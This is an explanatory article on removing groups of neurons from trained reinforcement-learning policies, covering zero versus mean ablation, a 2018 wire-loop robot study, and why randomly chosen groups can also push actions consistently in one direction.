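# Removing groups of neurons from policies trained by reinforcement learning, and how their actions shift

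## Trained policies, neuron groups and what removal measures

Group ablation is a method of studying a trained neural network by switching off a group of its neurons, running it on the same inputs as before and comparing the outputs. When the network controls an agent, such as a robot or the player in a video game, the outputs are actions, and the comparison shows the direction in which the removed neurons had been shifting them. The idea comes from neuroscience. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical paper on explaining networks by intervening on their parts, compares the method to the way a neuroscientist damages a brain region, finds a deficit in behaviour and infers that the region helped produce that behaviour. With an artificial network, researchers can also restore the removed neurons, so they can test the next group in an otherwise intact network.

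Studies often report that removing a group of neurons shifts a policy's actions in a particular direction. *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (Lillian, Meyes and Meisen, 2018) examined a network controlling a robot that guides a metal loop along a wire. It reported that removing a group of neurons shifted the network's output in the same direction regardless of the input image. How to interpret such a finding depends on how the network produces its actions and on what the experimenters put in place of the removed neurons.

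### How reward shapes a policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. According to *Part 1*, the opening chapter of OpenAI's online introduction to the field, the agent receives an observation of its environment at every step, takes an action and gets back a reward, a number for how good or bad the current situation is. The environment changes, partly in response to the action. The total reward over an episode (one run from start to finish) is the return. The policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action or into action probabilities, and in deep reinforcement learning it is a neural network.

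Such a network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function to produce its activity. A common function, the ReLU, keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. A final step, the readout, converts the activities of the last hidden layer into the output.

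The form of the output depends on the actions available. If the agent must choose from a short list (left, right, jump), the readout gives each action a score, or logit, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. If the action is a quantity, such as a steering angle, the network may output a single value or the mean of a bell curve from which the agent draws the action.

Training adjusts the weights so that the expected return rises. One of the simplest algorithms, REINFORCE, runs an episode and then changes all the policy's weights $\theta$ together. The textbook-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the update as

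$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_k \gamma^{k-1}\, G_k\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)$ is the probability the policy assigned to the action it took at step $k$, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in weight space that makes that action more probable. $G_k$ is the reward from step $k$ onward, $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less, and $\eta$ sets the size of the change. The update makes actions that preceded high rewards more likely.

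$G_k$ varies a lot between episodes, so many algorithms train a second function alongside the policy. In these actor-critic methods, the actor is the policy and the critic estimates the expected return from a given state. The actor learns from the difference between how a step turned out and what the critic had predicted. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, built a version for continuous actions called DDPG. Its actor outputs a single action for each state, its critic estimates the return of that action in that state, and training adjusts the actor's weights to raise the critic's estimate. After training, the agent can act with the actor alone.

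*Reinforcement Learning* notes that the actor and critic often share one network with two sets of outputs. Some hidden neurons in such a network may contribute mainly to the critic's output, and removing them would barely change the actions. More generally, reward depends on what the agent does and doesn't specify what any particular neuron should compute. Any specialization among neurons is a by-product of training, and researchers have to look for it afterwards.

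### Two meanings of "ablation"

According to *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025), Newell introduced the word "ablation" to the study of technical systems, where it meant removing a component and observing how performance changes. In machine learning, the word now refers to two quite different procedures.

In most papers with an "ablation study", researchers leave out part of a system and train it again from scratch. Lillicrap and colleagues, for example, trained versions of DDPG without the target network (a slowly updated copy that steadies the critic's learning) and versions without batch normalisation (a rescaling of the numbers that enter each layer), and found that good performance across all their tasks required both. Such experiments show what helps an agent learn, but they don't show what particular neurons do in a trained agent, because every retrained network has new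 weights and may have learned to manage without the missing part.

Ablation, in the neuroscientific sense, means disabling some of a network's neurons after training and holding every other weight fixed, so the rest of the network cannot relearn.

Disabling a neuron still means giving it some value, because the next layer needs a number as input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) formally defines the usual choices. Zero ablation replaces the neuron's activity with 0. (Setting the neuron's own weights and bias to 0 has the same effect if it uses a ReLU, which outputs 0 for an input of 0.) Mean ablation replaces the activity with its average over a set of inputs. Resample ablation uses the neuron's activity on another input drawn at random, while counterfactual ablation uses its activity on an input chosen to differ from the original only in the feature under study.

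Li and Janson separate two ways any of these replacements can do harm. The replacement deletes information the neuron carried about the current input. It may also insert false information, which they call spoofing, by giving later layers a value that belongs to a different input or fits no input from training. They compared the standard methods with an "optimal" constant, chosen to do the least possible damage, in the language model GPT-2 small on a task of completing sentences with the right name. For the median component, the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero and 33.0% as much as the mean. They attribute the extra damage from zero and the mean to spoofing.

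*Circuit Breaking* (2023) gives the same reason for preferring the mean: zero can be a highly unusual value for a neuron and so act as a strong signal. But *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that zeros did significantly less damage than means in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), Li and Subramani zeroed parts of several language models, repeated the work with means and reached the same conclusions. All of these experiments measured how far a network's performance fell, either as lost accuracy or, in Li and Janson's case, as departure from the intact model's predictions. Simple algebra shows how the choice between zero and the mean affects the direction of an action.

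### The shift and its two parts

The shift is the ablated network's output minus the intact network's output on the same input. Take a policy whose readout is linear, with one output $u$ (say, steering, where positive means left):

$$u(x) = b + \sum_i w_i\, a_i(x)$$

where $x$ is the observation, $a_i(x)$ the activity of neuron $i$ in the last hidden layer, $w_i$ its weight in the readout and $b$ a bias. Zero ablation of a group $G$ in that layer deletes the group's terms from the sum and touches nothing else, so the shift is

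$$s_G(x) = -\sum_{i \in G} w_i\, a_i(x)$$

Removing a group shifts the action by the group's contribution with the sign reversed. If the steering moves right when the group is removed, the group was pushing it left.

Writing $\bar a_i$ for the neuron's average activity over the test inputs splits the shift in two:

$$s_G(x) = \underbrace{-\sum_{i \in G} w_i\, \bar a_i}_{\text{constant part}} \;\; \underbrace{-\sum_{i \in G} w_i\,\bigl(a_i(x) - \bar a_i\bigr)}_{\text{varying part}}$$

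The constant part is the same on every input, so it is equivalent to a change in the bias $b$. The varying part contains all the information that the group passes on about the current observation.

Suppose a group contributes +1.0, +0.5 and +0.3 to the steering on three images, where positive values steer left. Zero ablation removes the whole contribution, so it shifts the steering by −1.0, −0.5 and −0.3, which is to the right every time. Mean ablation keeps the group's average contribution of +0.6 and removes only the variation around it. Its shifts are −0.4, +0.1 and +0.3, which is to the right on the first image and to the left on the other two. Zero ablation therefore suggests that the group consistently steers left, while mean ablation does not.

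Replacing the group's activity with its activity on another input $x'$ shifts the action by $\sum_{i \in G} w_i\,(a_i(x') - a_i(x))$. Averaged over many choices of $x'$, this shift is again the varying part. So with a linear readout, neither mean nor resample ablation can shift the action in one direction on average, provided the replacements come from the test inputs. The mean is also the constant replacement that does the least damage, measured by squared error, so it is the optimal ablation in Li and Janson's sense. The constant part is real, since the network's average action would be wrong without it, but it is not evidence that the group responds to anything in the observation.

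The formula is exact only for the last hidden layer and only before any further processing of the output. Agents of the DDPG family pass the raw output through tanh, which squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1, as *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) describes. A raw shift of −0.5 then changes the action by 0.49 if the output started at 0.25, but by only 0.06 if it started at 2. The action still moves in the same direction as the raw output, but the size of the change depends on the starting value. When the removed group is in an earlier layer, the change passes through further neurons before it reaches the readout, so researchers have to measure the shift by running the damaged network.

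With discrete actions there is no single steering value to subtract, and a change in one logit means little by itself, because adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities as they were. The log-odds of two actions, $\log(p_\text{left}/p_\text{right})$, are free of this problem. They equal the difference between the two logits, so the linear formula carries over with $w_i$ replaced by the difference between the neuron's two readout weights:

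$$\Delta \log \frac{p_\text{left}}{p_\text{right}} = -\sum_{i \in G} \bigl(w_i^\text{left} - w_i^\text{right}\bigr)\, a_i(x)$$

Changes in probability are easier to picture but depend on the starting point. With only two actions, lowering the log-odds of "left" by 1 reduces its probability from 50% to 27% if the policy was undecided, but from 98% to 95% if it was nearly certain. An experimenter who records only the most probable action would see only the first change. For a policy that draws its action from a bell curve, comparing the means before and after removal avoids sampling noise, since two random draws would differ even if no neurons were removed.

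### Ways of forming a group

Removing a single neuron often has too little effect to measure, and there are too many possible groups to test them all, so every experiment needs a rule for choosing groups. The simplest rule is to group neurons by position, for example by splitting a layer of 100 neurons into ten blocks of ten in the order the software stores them. That order is arbitrary in a fully connected layer, where every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer, because swapping two neurons along with all their weights does not change the network's behaviour. Convolutional layers, which process images, have more structure because each channel applies one detector at every position in the image. A channel is therefore a natural group, and neighbouring neurons within it respond to neighbouring parts of the image.

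To group neurons by activity, researchers record them while running the policy on many observations, then put together those that are active at the same moments, or more active under one condition than another. The weakness of this method is that a neuron can be active during left turns without causing them. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work on language models that chose neurons by comparing their activity between conditions. Removing the neurons chosen for language confirmed that they mattered to language tasks, but the same approach gave mixed results for reasoning.

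An algorithm can group neurons by their connections without using any observations. It searches the trained weights for modules, which are groups of neurons with strong connections to each other and weak connections to the rest of the network. Researchers cannot tell what a module is for from the weights alone, so they have to remove it to find out.

The last way to group neurons is by the effect of removing them. Experimenters remove neurons or small blocks one at a time, record how the output shifts, and group those with similar effects. This takes too long in a large network, so the effects have to be estimated. Han and colleagues multiplied the difference in a neuron's activity between two versions of a problem by the sensitivity of the model's answer to that neuron. They selected the top 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks, then checked the estimate by actually replacing the neurons'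 activity. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks of the same broad kind (language, formal, physical or social reasoning) and by 2.5% on tasks of a different kind.

A group of neurons chosen for its effect will show that effect partly by luck on the inputs used to choose it. To guard against this, Li and Subramani selected neurons on 1,000 examples and measured the effect on 200 others.

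### Stored observations and running agents

A fixed-input test feeds stored observations to the intact and the damaged network and compares the outputs. Both receive the same input, so the missing neurons account for the whole difference, and this is the setting where the shift is clearly defined. The test is limited because the observations usually come from the intact agent's runs, and a damaged agent might never reach those situations or might spend its time in others.

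In a closed-loop test, the damaged agent acts in the environment. Its first altered action changes the next observation. From then on, it and the intact agent are in different situations, so comparing their actions step by step no longer isolates the effect of removing the group. Researchers instead measure return or how often the agent reaches its goal.

The two tests can disagree in either direction. A car with a constant push to the right drifts right, so its camera shows the road further to the left. If the remaining neurons respond by steering left, the car settles slightly off centre and loses little reward. Small errors can also compound. OpenAI writes the probability of a whole run as a product that includes one factor from the policy for each step. If damage lowers the chance of a correct action from 99% to 95%, the chance of fifty correct actions in a row falls from 61% to 8%.

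### Necessary and sufficient groups

A group is necessary for a behaviour if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if it can produce the behaviour with the rest of the network ablated. Removing any sizeable set of neurons is likely to do some harm, so Li and Subramani count only the harm beyond that of a random control, a set of the same size and composition drawn from outside the group:

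$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the control} - \text{accuracy without the group}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

For a policy, return or the share of correct left turns can replace accuracy, but the division doesn't make sense in tasks with negative returns.

The replacement value matters even more when testing whether a group is sufficient, because nearly all the network's neurons are replaced. At a linear readout, setting every neuron outside the group to zero also removes those neurons' constant contributions to the action. A group that carries all the information needed for steering could then fail the test only because the average action is wrong. Holding the other neurons at their means avoids this.

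Neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other. If two groups of neurons can each produce a left turn, removing one may change little because the other remains. Each group is sufficient but not necessary, which is called redundancy. A group that only passes on the camera image may be necessary for turning left but not sufficient for any action.

Such a group would be just as necessary for turning right, and testing only left turns would not reveal this. Li and Subramani found this pattern in language models when they removed large components (attention heads and whole feed-forward layers). Under one of their two selection methods, removing a task's own set lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing sets that belonged to other tasks. Under the other method, the difference was 5.4 points. Sets of individual neurons were far more specific to their task, but they varied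 widely between examples of the same task. Neurons that appeared in the sets for at least half of the examples typically made up about 4% of the set for any one example.

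## The 2018 wire-loop robot experiment

Lillian and colleagues looked for two features of the brain in a trained policy. The first is resistance to damage, since a brain can often keep most of its abilities after losing many neurons or even a large area. The second is specialization, as in the motor cortex, where different regions control different parts of the body. To test for both, they removed one group of neurons after another from networks that had learned to steer an industrial robot.

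### The task and the robot

In the wire-loop game, a player moves a metal loop along a bent wire from one end to the other without letting the loop touch the wire. Meyes, Scheiderer and Meisen trained a robot to play it in *Continuous Motion Planning for Industrial Robots based on Direct Sensory Input* (2018), and Lillian and colleagues reused the robot's policy with slight changes. Scheiderer, who now publishes as Bitter, described the set-up in detail in a 2025 dissertation, *Modular Transfer Reinforcement Learning in Industrial Robotics*.

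The wire is 150 cm long and 1 cm thick, and the experimenters can bend it into any shape between its two fixed ends. The robot arm holds a tool with two metal rods that form a loop around the wire. The wire and loop are two halves of an electrical circuit, so any contact closes the circuit and loses the game. A camera on the tool photographs the stretch of wire just ahead, and software shrinks each photograph to 40 by 40 colour pixels, or 4,800 numbers, before passing it to the policy. This input covers only the next few centimetres of wire and doesn't include the loop's position along it.

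At each step the policy outputs three numbers:

| Action component | Range | Largest movement |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0 to 1 | 3 cm |
| Sideways (positive is left) | −1 to 1 | 3 cm either way |
| Rotation (positive is left) | −1 to 1 | 90° either way |

A shift of 0.1 is thus worth 3 mm of sideways movement or 9° of rotation. The robot cannot move straight backwards.

In Bitter's account, the reward at step $t$ is

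$$r_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{on contact, or after 10 steps without a checkpoint} \\ +1 & \text{at the goal or a checkpoint} \\ \beta f_t - (1-\beta)\,\dfrac{t - t_\text{cp}}{10} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $f_t$ is the forward component of the action, $t_\text{cp}$ is the step at which the loop reached its last checkpoint, and $\beta$ balances the two terms. The loop reaches a new checkpoint whenever it gets 5 cm away from the previous one. Lillian and colleagues mention a simpler penalty of −1 for each motion without progress, so their version may have differed. In either version it pays to keep moving forward, which probably explains why the forward output hardly changed from image to image. They left it out of the analysis because it was so constant.

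Bitter reports that the original policy solved an S-shaped wire after 700 training episodes, which took 23 minutes. Its final run needed 69 steps, against a minimum of about 50 for a wire of that length. However, the policies rarely learned to move straight ahead, even on a straight stretch of wire, and their motion was inaccurate and highly variable. A policy would behave this way if its leftward and rightward contributions did not quite cancel, although Lillian and colleagues did not test this explanation.

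### The network and its ten groups

The policy is the actor network of a DDPG agent. It starts with three convolutional layers of 30, 15 and 10 channels, with filters of 5×5, 5×5 and 3×3. Each layer is followed by a ReLU and a pooling step that keeps only the largest value in each 2×2 square, halving the image's width and height. The network ends with two fully connected layers of 400 and 200 neurons and three outputs.

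Lillian and colleagues divided the second-to-last layer into ten groups of adjacent neurons. For each group in turn, they set all its weights and biases to zero, ran the network on every test image, and then restored the group. They don't say how many neurons were in each group. If the three outputs together count as the last layer, the second-to-last is the layer of 200, and each group has 20 neurons. If the layers are counted differently, it could be the layer of 400, with 40 neurons per group.

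According to Bitter, the original policy had a separate branch of 200 neurons for each of its three action components, so removing neurons from one branch could only have changed that component. The modified network seems to have a single shared layer before the outputs. If so, every group of neurons can affect both the sideways motion and the rotation.

The ablated layer is fully connected, so the ten groups of neighbouring neurons are arbitrary samples of it. The argument for grouping neighbours was that convolution preserves the layout of an image, so adjacent neurons should represent similar things. Lillian and colleagues accept that the division "might be arbitrary" and use the outputs to determine what each group does on average.

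The description must be wrong or incomplete where it lists ReLU as the function applied to the three outputs. ReLU never produces a negative number, but the sideways and rotation components range from −1 to 1, so a policy with ReLU outputs could never steer right. Presumably the network used a different final function, or a further step rescaled its outputs. If that function always increases with its input, as tanh does, it could have distorted the sizes of the shifts but not their direction.

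### Comparing fifty removals

Lillian and colleagues trained five networks on different wire paths and stopped each training run once the network could navigate a wire. Every network started from random weights, so there is no reason to expect the third group in one network to do the same job as the third group in another. They looked for matching groups across networks by comparing the effects of removing them.

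They used 24 images, eight in each of three categories. The paper doesn't list the categories, though one example refers to images of left-turning wires. For each removal they recorded the sideways and rotation outputs on all 24 images, which gives 48 numbers. They treated these numbers as the coordinates of a point in what they call the expanded action space. Written as shifts from the intact network, the coordinates of one removal are

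$$p = (\Delta\ell_1, \Delta\rho_1, \Delta\ell_2, \Delta\rho_2, \ldots, \Delta\ell_{24}, \Delta\rho_{24})$$

where $\Delta\ell_j$ is the change in the sideways output on image $j$ and $\Delta\rho_j$ is the change in rotation. Ten removals in each of five networks give 50 points. Two points lie close together if the two removals had similar effects on the same images.

The next step was to normalize the data from each network. The paper doesn't say how, or whether the coordinates were the shifts themselves or the damaged network's raw outputs. If normalizing included subtracting the average of a network's ten points, using shifts or raw outputs gives the same result, because they differ only by the intact network's outputs, which are the same for all ten removals and cancel out.

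**K-means** then sorted the points into clusters. The experimenter chooses the number of clusters, $k$, and the algorithm places $k$ centres among the points. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its assigned points, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Each round reduces, or leaves unchanged, the total squared distance

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{p \in C_j} \lVert p - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

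where $C_j$ is a cluster and $\mu_j$ its centre.

The ten groups of neurons in each network existed before the clustering began, and k-means sorted only the effects of removing them. A cluster in this experiment is a set of removals with similar effects, mostly from different networks, and the neurons removed may have no connection with each other.

K-means returns $k$ clusters for any data, including data with no natural divisions, so the experimenter needs some way to choose $k$. Lillian and colleagues used the **silhouette score**. For a point $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the other points in its own cluster. Let $b_i$ be its average distance to the points of the nearest other cluster. The point's score is

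$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

and the score of the whole clustering is the average over all points. It is close to 1 when clusters are compact and far apart, near 0 when points lie between clusters, and negative when points are closer to another cluster than to their own.

Suppose four removals shift the sideways output by −0.5, −0.4, 0 and 0.1, and k-means puts the two negative values in one cluster and the other two in another. The −0.5 removal is 0.1 away from its partner and an average of 0.55 away from the other pair, so its score is (0.55 − 0.1)/0.55, or about 0.82.

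The points have too many coordinates to plot directly, so the experiment also used **principal component analysis** (PCA) to draw them in two dimensions. PCA finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread. These two directions become the axes of the plot. The clustering came first and used all 48 coordinates, so the plot did not affect the clusters.

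### What the removals did

In every network, removing a group shifted the output in one direction regardless of the image. Only a few removals caused a large shift.

This regularity makes the expanded action space simpler than its 48 dimensions suggest. In the extreme case, removing a group would shift the sideways output by the same amount $c$ on every image and the rotation by the same amount $d$. Two numbers would then describe the whole removal, and the distance between two removals would be

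$$\lVert p - p' \rVert = \sqrt{24}\,\sqrt{(c - c')^2 + (d - d')^2}$$

Before normalization, all 50 points would lie on a plane, and k-means would group them by the size and direction of two steering offsets. The actual shifts kept their direction but may have varied in size, so the real data could lie anywhere between this extreme and a high-dimensional pattern. The share of the total variance along the first two PCA directions would help settle this, but the paper doesn't report it.

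Lillian and colleagues tried every number of clusters from 2 to 12 and got the best silhouette score, 0.309, with six. They concluded that the groups fall into six types, with six "loosely-defined roles". A point scores 0.309 when its average distance to the other points in its cluster is about 69% of its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The clusters are therefore distinguishable but not well separated.

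They argue for six clusters because the score for six was 4.9 interquartile ranges above the median, while all the other scores were within 1.5 interquartile ranges of it. The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of a set of values. This is good evidence that six clusters fit these 50 points better than five or seven, but weaker evidence of how much better, because the other scores were close together. If the interquartile range was 0.01, for example, the score for six was only 0.049 above the median.

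The six clusters also need not correspond to six functions, because k-means separates points by the size of an effect as well as its direction. A group that pushes the loop strongly left and one that pushes it weakly left can end up in different clusters. In the paper's example, removing groups from either of two clusters shifted the sideways output strongly to the right. Groups in both clusters had therefore been pushing the loop left, and the two clusters must have differed in strength, in their effect on rotation, or in how the shift varied between images.

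Three of the six clusters contained groups from all five networks, and the other three contained groups from four. This wide spread was easier to obtain because each network had ten groups to distribute over the six clusters. Only a comparison with random groups can show whether chance would produce it.

In tests on stored images, no single removal completely destroyed the network's ability to produce a given action. Lillian and colleagues report no runs in which a damaged network controlled the robot, so it is unknown how many of the 50 could still have finished a wire. Such runs would have been laborious. Bitter recalls that each collision could slightly change the shape of the wire, and that the wire often caught on the loop when the robot moved back to its starting position.

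### Localized function and resistance to damage

Lillian and colleagues concluded that the network, like the brain, shows "clear localization of function" and resists damage. The best argument for this is that similar effects recurred in separately trained networks. The five networks had different starting weights and learned from different wires, and nothing in the design assigned a function to any group. Yet each group had a consistent effect, and every type of effect appeared in at least four of the five networks. If removing neurons simply caused disorder, the shift might go left on one image and right on the next, and the effects might differ between networks. On the localization reading, steering a loop along a wire requires some neurons that push left and others that push right, and training produces both every time, though in different places.

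The policy resists damage because several groups of neurons contribute to each movement. If one group that helps the loop move right is removed, the others still produce a weaker version of that movement.

The results fit less well with the paper's description of a specialized group. Lillian and colleagues wrote that if a region helps turn the robot left, removing it should change the outputs on images of left-turning wires. A group that responds to left bends should be nearly inactive on right bends, so removing it should have little effect there. Instead, the outputs shifted in the same direction on every image. A group that adds a fixed amount of left steering, whatever the camera shows, would also produce this result, because zero ablation removes a group's constant contribution too.

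The two possibilities differ in the size of the shifts. A group specialized for left bends might shift the output by 0.3 on left bends and 0.05 elsewhere, always in the same direction, while a group that is only an offset might shift it by 0.15 everywhere. The 48 numbers recorded for each removal would distinguish these cases, but the paper reports only the consistent direction and the average change for each cluster.

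The comparison with the brain is also looser than the word "localization" implies. In the motor cortex, neurons that control the same part of the body lie near each other. The experiment could not have found such a map in a fully connected layer. It showed only that some groups affect the output differently from others.

A less biological explanation for the resistance to damage is dropout, a training technique that switches off neurons at random. The network used a dropout rate of 0.2, which silences about 40 neurons at a time in a layer of 200. Each ablation removed a single group of 20, so the policy had learned to act with about twice as many neurons missing. The two kinds of damage differ slightly, because dropout usually scales up the remaining neurons to keep the average total the same, and the ablations did not. A network trained without dropout would have been a useful comparison,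 but Bitter reports that all attempts to train the original policy without it failed.

Lillian and colleagues describe the study as a first step. They write of the "average function" of a group because its neurons may not all do the same thing. A group with equally strong left-pushing and right-pushing neurons would barely change the output, so it would seem to have no function. They call for larger datasets, since training on a physical robot in real time had limited theirs. They also raise group size as an issue, because they divided the layer in only one way, and smaller or larger groups might have revealed different roles. *How Do You Act?* (2020) later varied the group size in other reinforcement-learning agents, zeroing a sliding window that covered between 5% and 90% of a layer.

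## Results that random groups would also give

Lillian and colleagues took a consistent shift as a sign that a group of neurons has a function. To judge that inference, we need to know what happens when we remove random neurons from a layer with no specialized groups. Simple algebra gives most of the answer and reproduces a good part of the 2018 result.

### The order of neurons in a layer

Let $z$ be the numbers that enter a fully connected layer, $V$ the matrix of the layer's weights and $c$ its biases. The activities are $a = \varphi(Vz + c)$, where $\varphi$ is the ReLU or another function that acts on each neuron separately, and the output is $u = wa + b$, where $w$ is the row of readout weights. Now reorder the neurons with a permutation matrix $P$, moving each neuron's weights along with it. The output stays the same:

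$$wP^\top \varphi(PVz + Pc) + b \;=\; wP^\top P\,\varphi(Vz + c) + b \;=\; u$$

A layer of 200 neurons can be arranged in 200! orders without changing the network's behavior, as long as each neuron keeps its connections. This is called permutation symmetry. An experimenter could split the layer into ten groups of 20 in about $10^{184}$ ways.

Training doesn't favour any order either. In the usual procedure, the starting weights of all neurons in a layer are independent draws from the same distribution, and the same update rule applies to each neuron. Dropout silences every neuron with the same probability. Reordering the neurons at the start would therefore only reorder them at the end. All orderings of a trained layer are equally likely, so any 20 adjacent neurons are a random sample of the layer. Unless the wire-loop networks had unusual starting weights, their ten groups were random too.

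Lillian and colleagues' argument that convolution makes neighbouring neurons alike holds within the convolutional layers, but not in the layer after them. If the convolutional layers pad the edges of the image, the last pooling step leaves ten channels of 5 by 5 values, and adjacent values in a channel describe adjacent patches of the photograph. But every neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of all 250 values, with starting weights unrelated to its neighbour's, so neighbours have no more in common than any other pair. The argument would justify removing patches of the last convolutional layer instead, such as everything on the left side of the image.

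### Why a random group pushes one way

A ReLU neuron never has negative activity, so its average activity is positive unless it is silent on every test image. The constant part of a group's shift, $-\sum w_i \bar a_i$, is then zero only if the positive and negative terms cancel exactly, and in a random group they rarely do. Removing almost any group will therefore push the average action one way or the other. (Neurons that use tanh can be negative as well as positive, so their averages may be close to zero and this effect may be much weaker.)

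A non-zero average doesn't guarantee the same direction on every image. For that, the constant part has to outweigh the varying part. Suppose that every neuron in the layer has average activity $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ across images, that the neurons vary independently, and that the readout weights are random with an average of zero. Then

$$\frac{\text{size of constant part}}{\text{typical size of varying part}} = \frac{\mu}{\sigma} \cdot \frac{\left|\sum w_i\right|}{\sqrt{\sum w_i^2}}$$

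The second factor is about 0.7 for a typical random group, and it hardly depends on the size of the group. If the varying part follows a bell curve and the images are unrelated to each other, the share of random groups that shift the output in the same direction on all 24 images is roughly as follows:

| Average activity divided by its standard deviation | Random groups with one direction on all 24 images |
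|---|---|
| 10 | 85% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 1 | 8% |
| 0.7 | 2% |

In the third row, the ratio is 1, so the constant part and the 24 varying parts (with their signs reversed) are 25 draws from the same distribution. The shift keeps one sign only if the constant part is the largest or smallest of the 25, which has a probability of 2/25. The last row describes neurons that are silent half the time, with weighted sums that follow a bell curve around zero.

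Removing a random group of neurons shifts the action in a consistent direction when the neurons' activity changes little from image to image. The wire-loop photographs all came from one camera pointed at a wire, so many neurons may have been fairly steady. Neurons also tend to vary together, which makes the directions more consistent. If a brighter photograph raised every activity in the layer by the same proportion, removing any given group would still shift the action in the same direction.

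Lillian and colleagues also found that only a few groups changed the action greatly. Chance produces this pattern too. If the ten shifts are draws from a bell curve centred on zero, the largest is typically about 2.7 times the size of the median one.

### Leftward and rightward groups have to balance

When the groups divide up the whole last hidden layer, so that each neuron belongs to exactly one group, their zero-ablation shifts on any input add up to a fixed amount:

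$$\sum_G s_G(x) = -\sum_i w_i\,a_i(x) = b - u(x)$$

If the output $u(x)$ is close to the bias $b$, the shifts add up to roughly zero. Unless they are all close to zero themselves, some must go left and others right, so the experimenter would find both kinds however they divided the layer.

In this example, a layer has six neurons in three groups, A, B and C. The readout weights are arbitrary, the bias is 0, and a positive output means steering left. With every activity at 1, the output is 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0, so the policy goes straight ahead. The table gives the shift from removing each group, first with every activity at 1 and then with each activity varying by up to 10% either way.

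| Group | Readout weights | Zero ablation, activities at 1 | Zero ablation, activities 0.9 to 1.1 | Mean ablation, activities 0.9 to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.3, +0.1 | −0.4 | −0.44 to −0.36 | −0.04 to +0.04 |
| B | −0.5, +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.23 to +0.37 | −0.07 to +0.07 |
| C | +0.2, −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.05 to +0.15 | −0.05 to +0.05 |

Zero-ablating a group always shifts the output in the same direction, whatever the input. No group was designed to do anything, and the direction of each shift depends only on which weights happened to be grouped together. For example, pairing the first neuron of A with the second neuron of C would give a group with weights of +0.3 and −0.3 and no average effect. An experimenter would still conclude that group A steers left and groups B and C steer right, with A and B having the strongest effects.

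The policy can still steer, because its output ranges from −0.16 to +0.16 as the activities vary, which is almost 5 mm to either side on the wire-loop robot's scale. All of that steering comes from small variations in activity, which the signs of the zero-ablation shifts don't reflect. Group C's shift could change sign only if the group's activities varied by more than 20%, and group B's only if they varied by more than 43%. Group A's shift could never change sign, because both of the group's weights are positive.

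The identity is exact only for a linear readout, before any function that squashes the output. It would apply to the wire-loop networks if the ablated layer was the last before the outputs. Whether leftward and rightward groups had to balance also depends on the networks' biases, which Lillian and colleagues don't report. A policy with a large positive bias and an average output near zero would mostly have groups that push right.

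### Zero and mean ablation measure different things

The last column of the table shows the shifts under mean ablation if each neuron's average activity is 1. Every group now shifts the output left on some inputs and right on others, and its average shift is zero, as it always is for mean ablation with a linear readout.

*Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) points out that fixing a neuron at a constant value is equivalent to removing it and adjusting the next layer's biases $b$. Mean ablation is thus zero ablation with the group's average contribution added to $b$, so it measures only how the group responds to differences between inputs.

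Mean ablation can separate the two explanations that the wire-loop experiment left open. Suppose a specialized group contributes +0.3 to the steering on the eight images of left bends and +0.05 on the other sixteen, an average of about +0.13. Mean ablation replaces the group's activity with its mean, which shifts the output by −0.17 on left bends and by +0.08 elsewhere. If a group instead contributes +0.15 on every image, mean ablation doesn't shift the output.

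Under mean ablation, the average shift over all images is zero even for the most specialized group, so it can't distinguish that group from a random one. Researchers who use this method need to compare categories of input or report the spread of the shifts.

### How much the replacement matters in practice

Han and colleagues compared three ways of replacing neuron values in the same language model. Their main experiment covered six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and used pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers. For example, one pair asks for the verb that follows "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table". Their main results come from counterfactual ablation, which replaces a neuron's value with its value on the other problem in the pair. They preferred this to setting neurons to zero because zero can fall outside a neuron's natural range and lower performance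 for reasons unrelated to the neuron's function.

They then repeated the test with means and zeros in one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy dropped after they ablated neurons selected for tasks in one domain. The number before the slash is the drop on other tasks in that domain, and the number after it is the drop on tasks in the other domains.

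| Domain | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

All three replacement methods did more damage within a domain than outside it, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on the method, though the size of the damage does. Counterfactual ablation did two to eight times as much damage within a domain as the other methods. Han and colleagues expected this, because counterfactual ablation pushes the model towards a wrong answer. Zero ablation did more damage than mean ablation in two domains and less in the other two.

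Li and Subramani found similar agreement when they compared zeros with means across pairs of tasks. The accuracy drops had a correlation of 0.97 for sets of large components. For sets of individual neurons, it was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how they selected the neurons.

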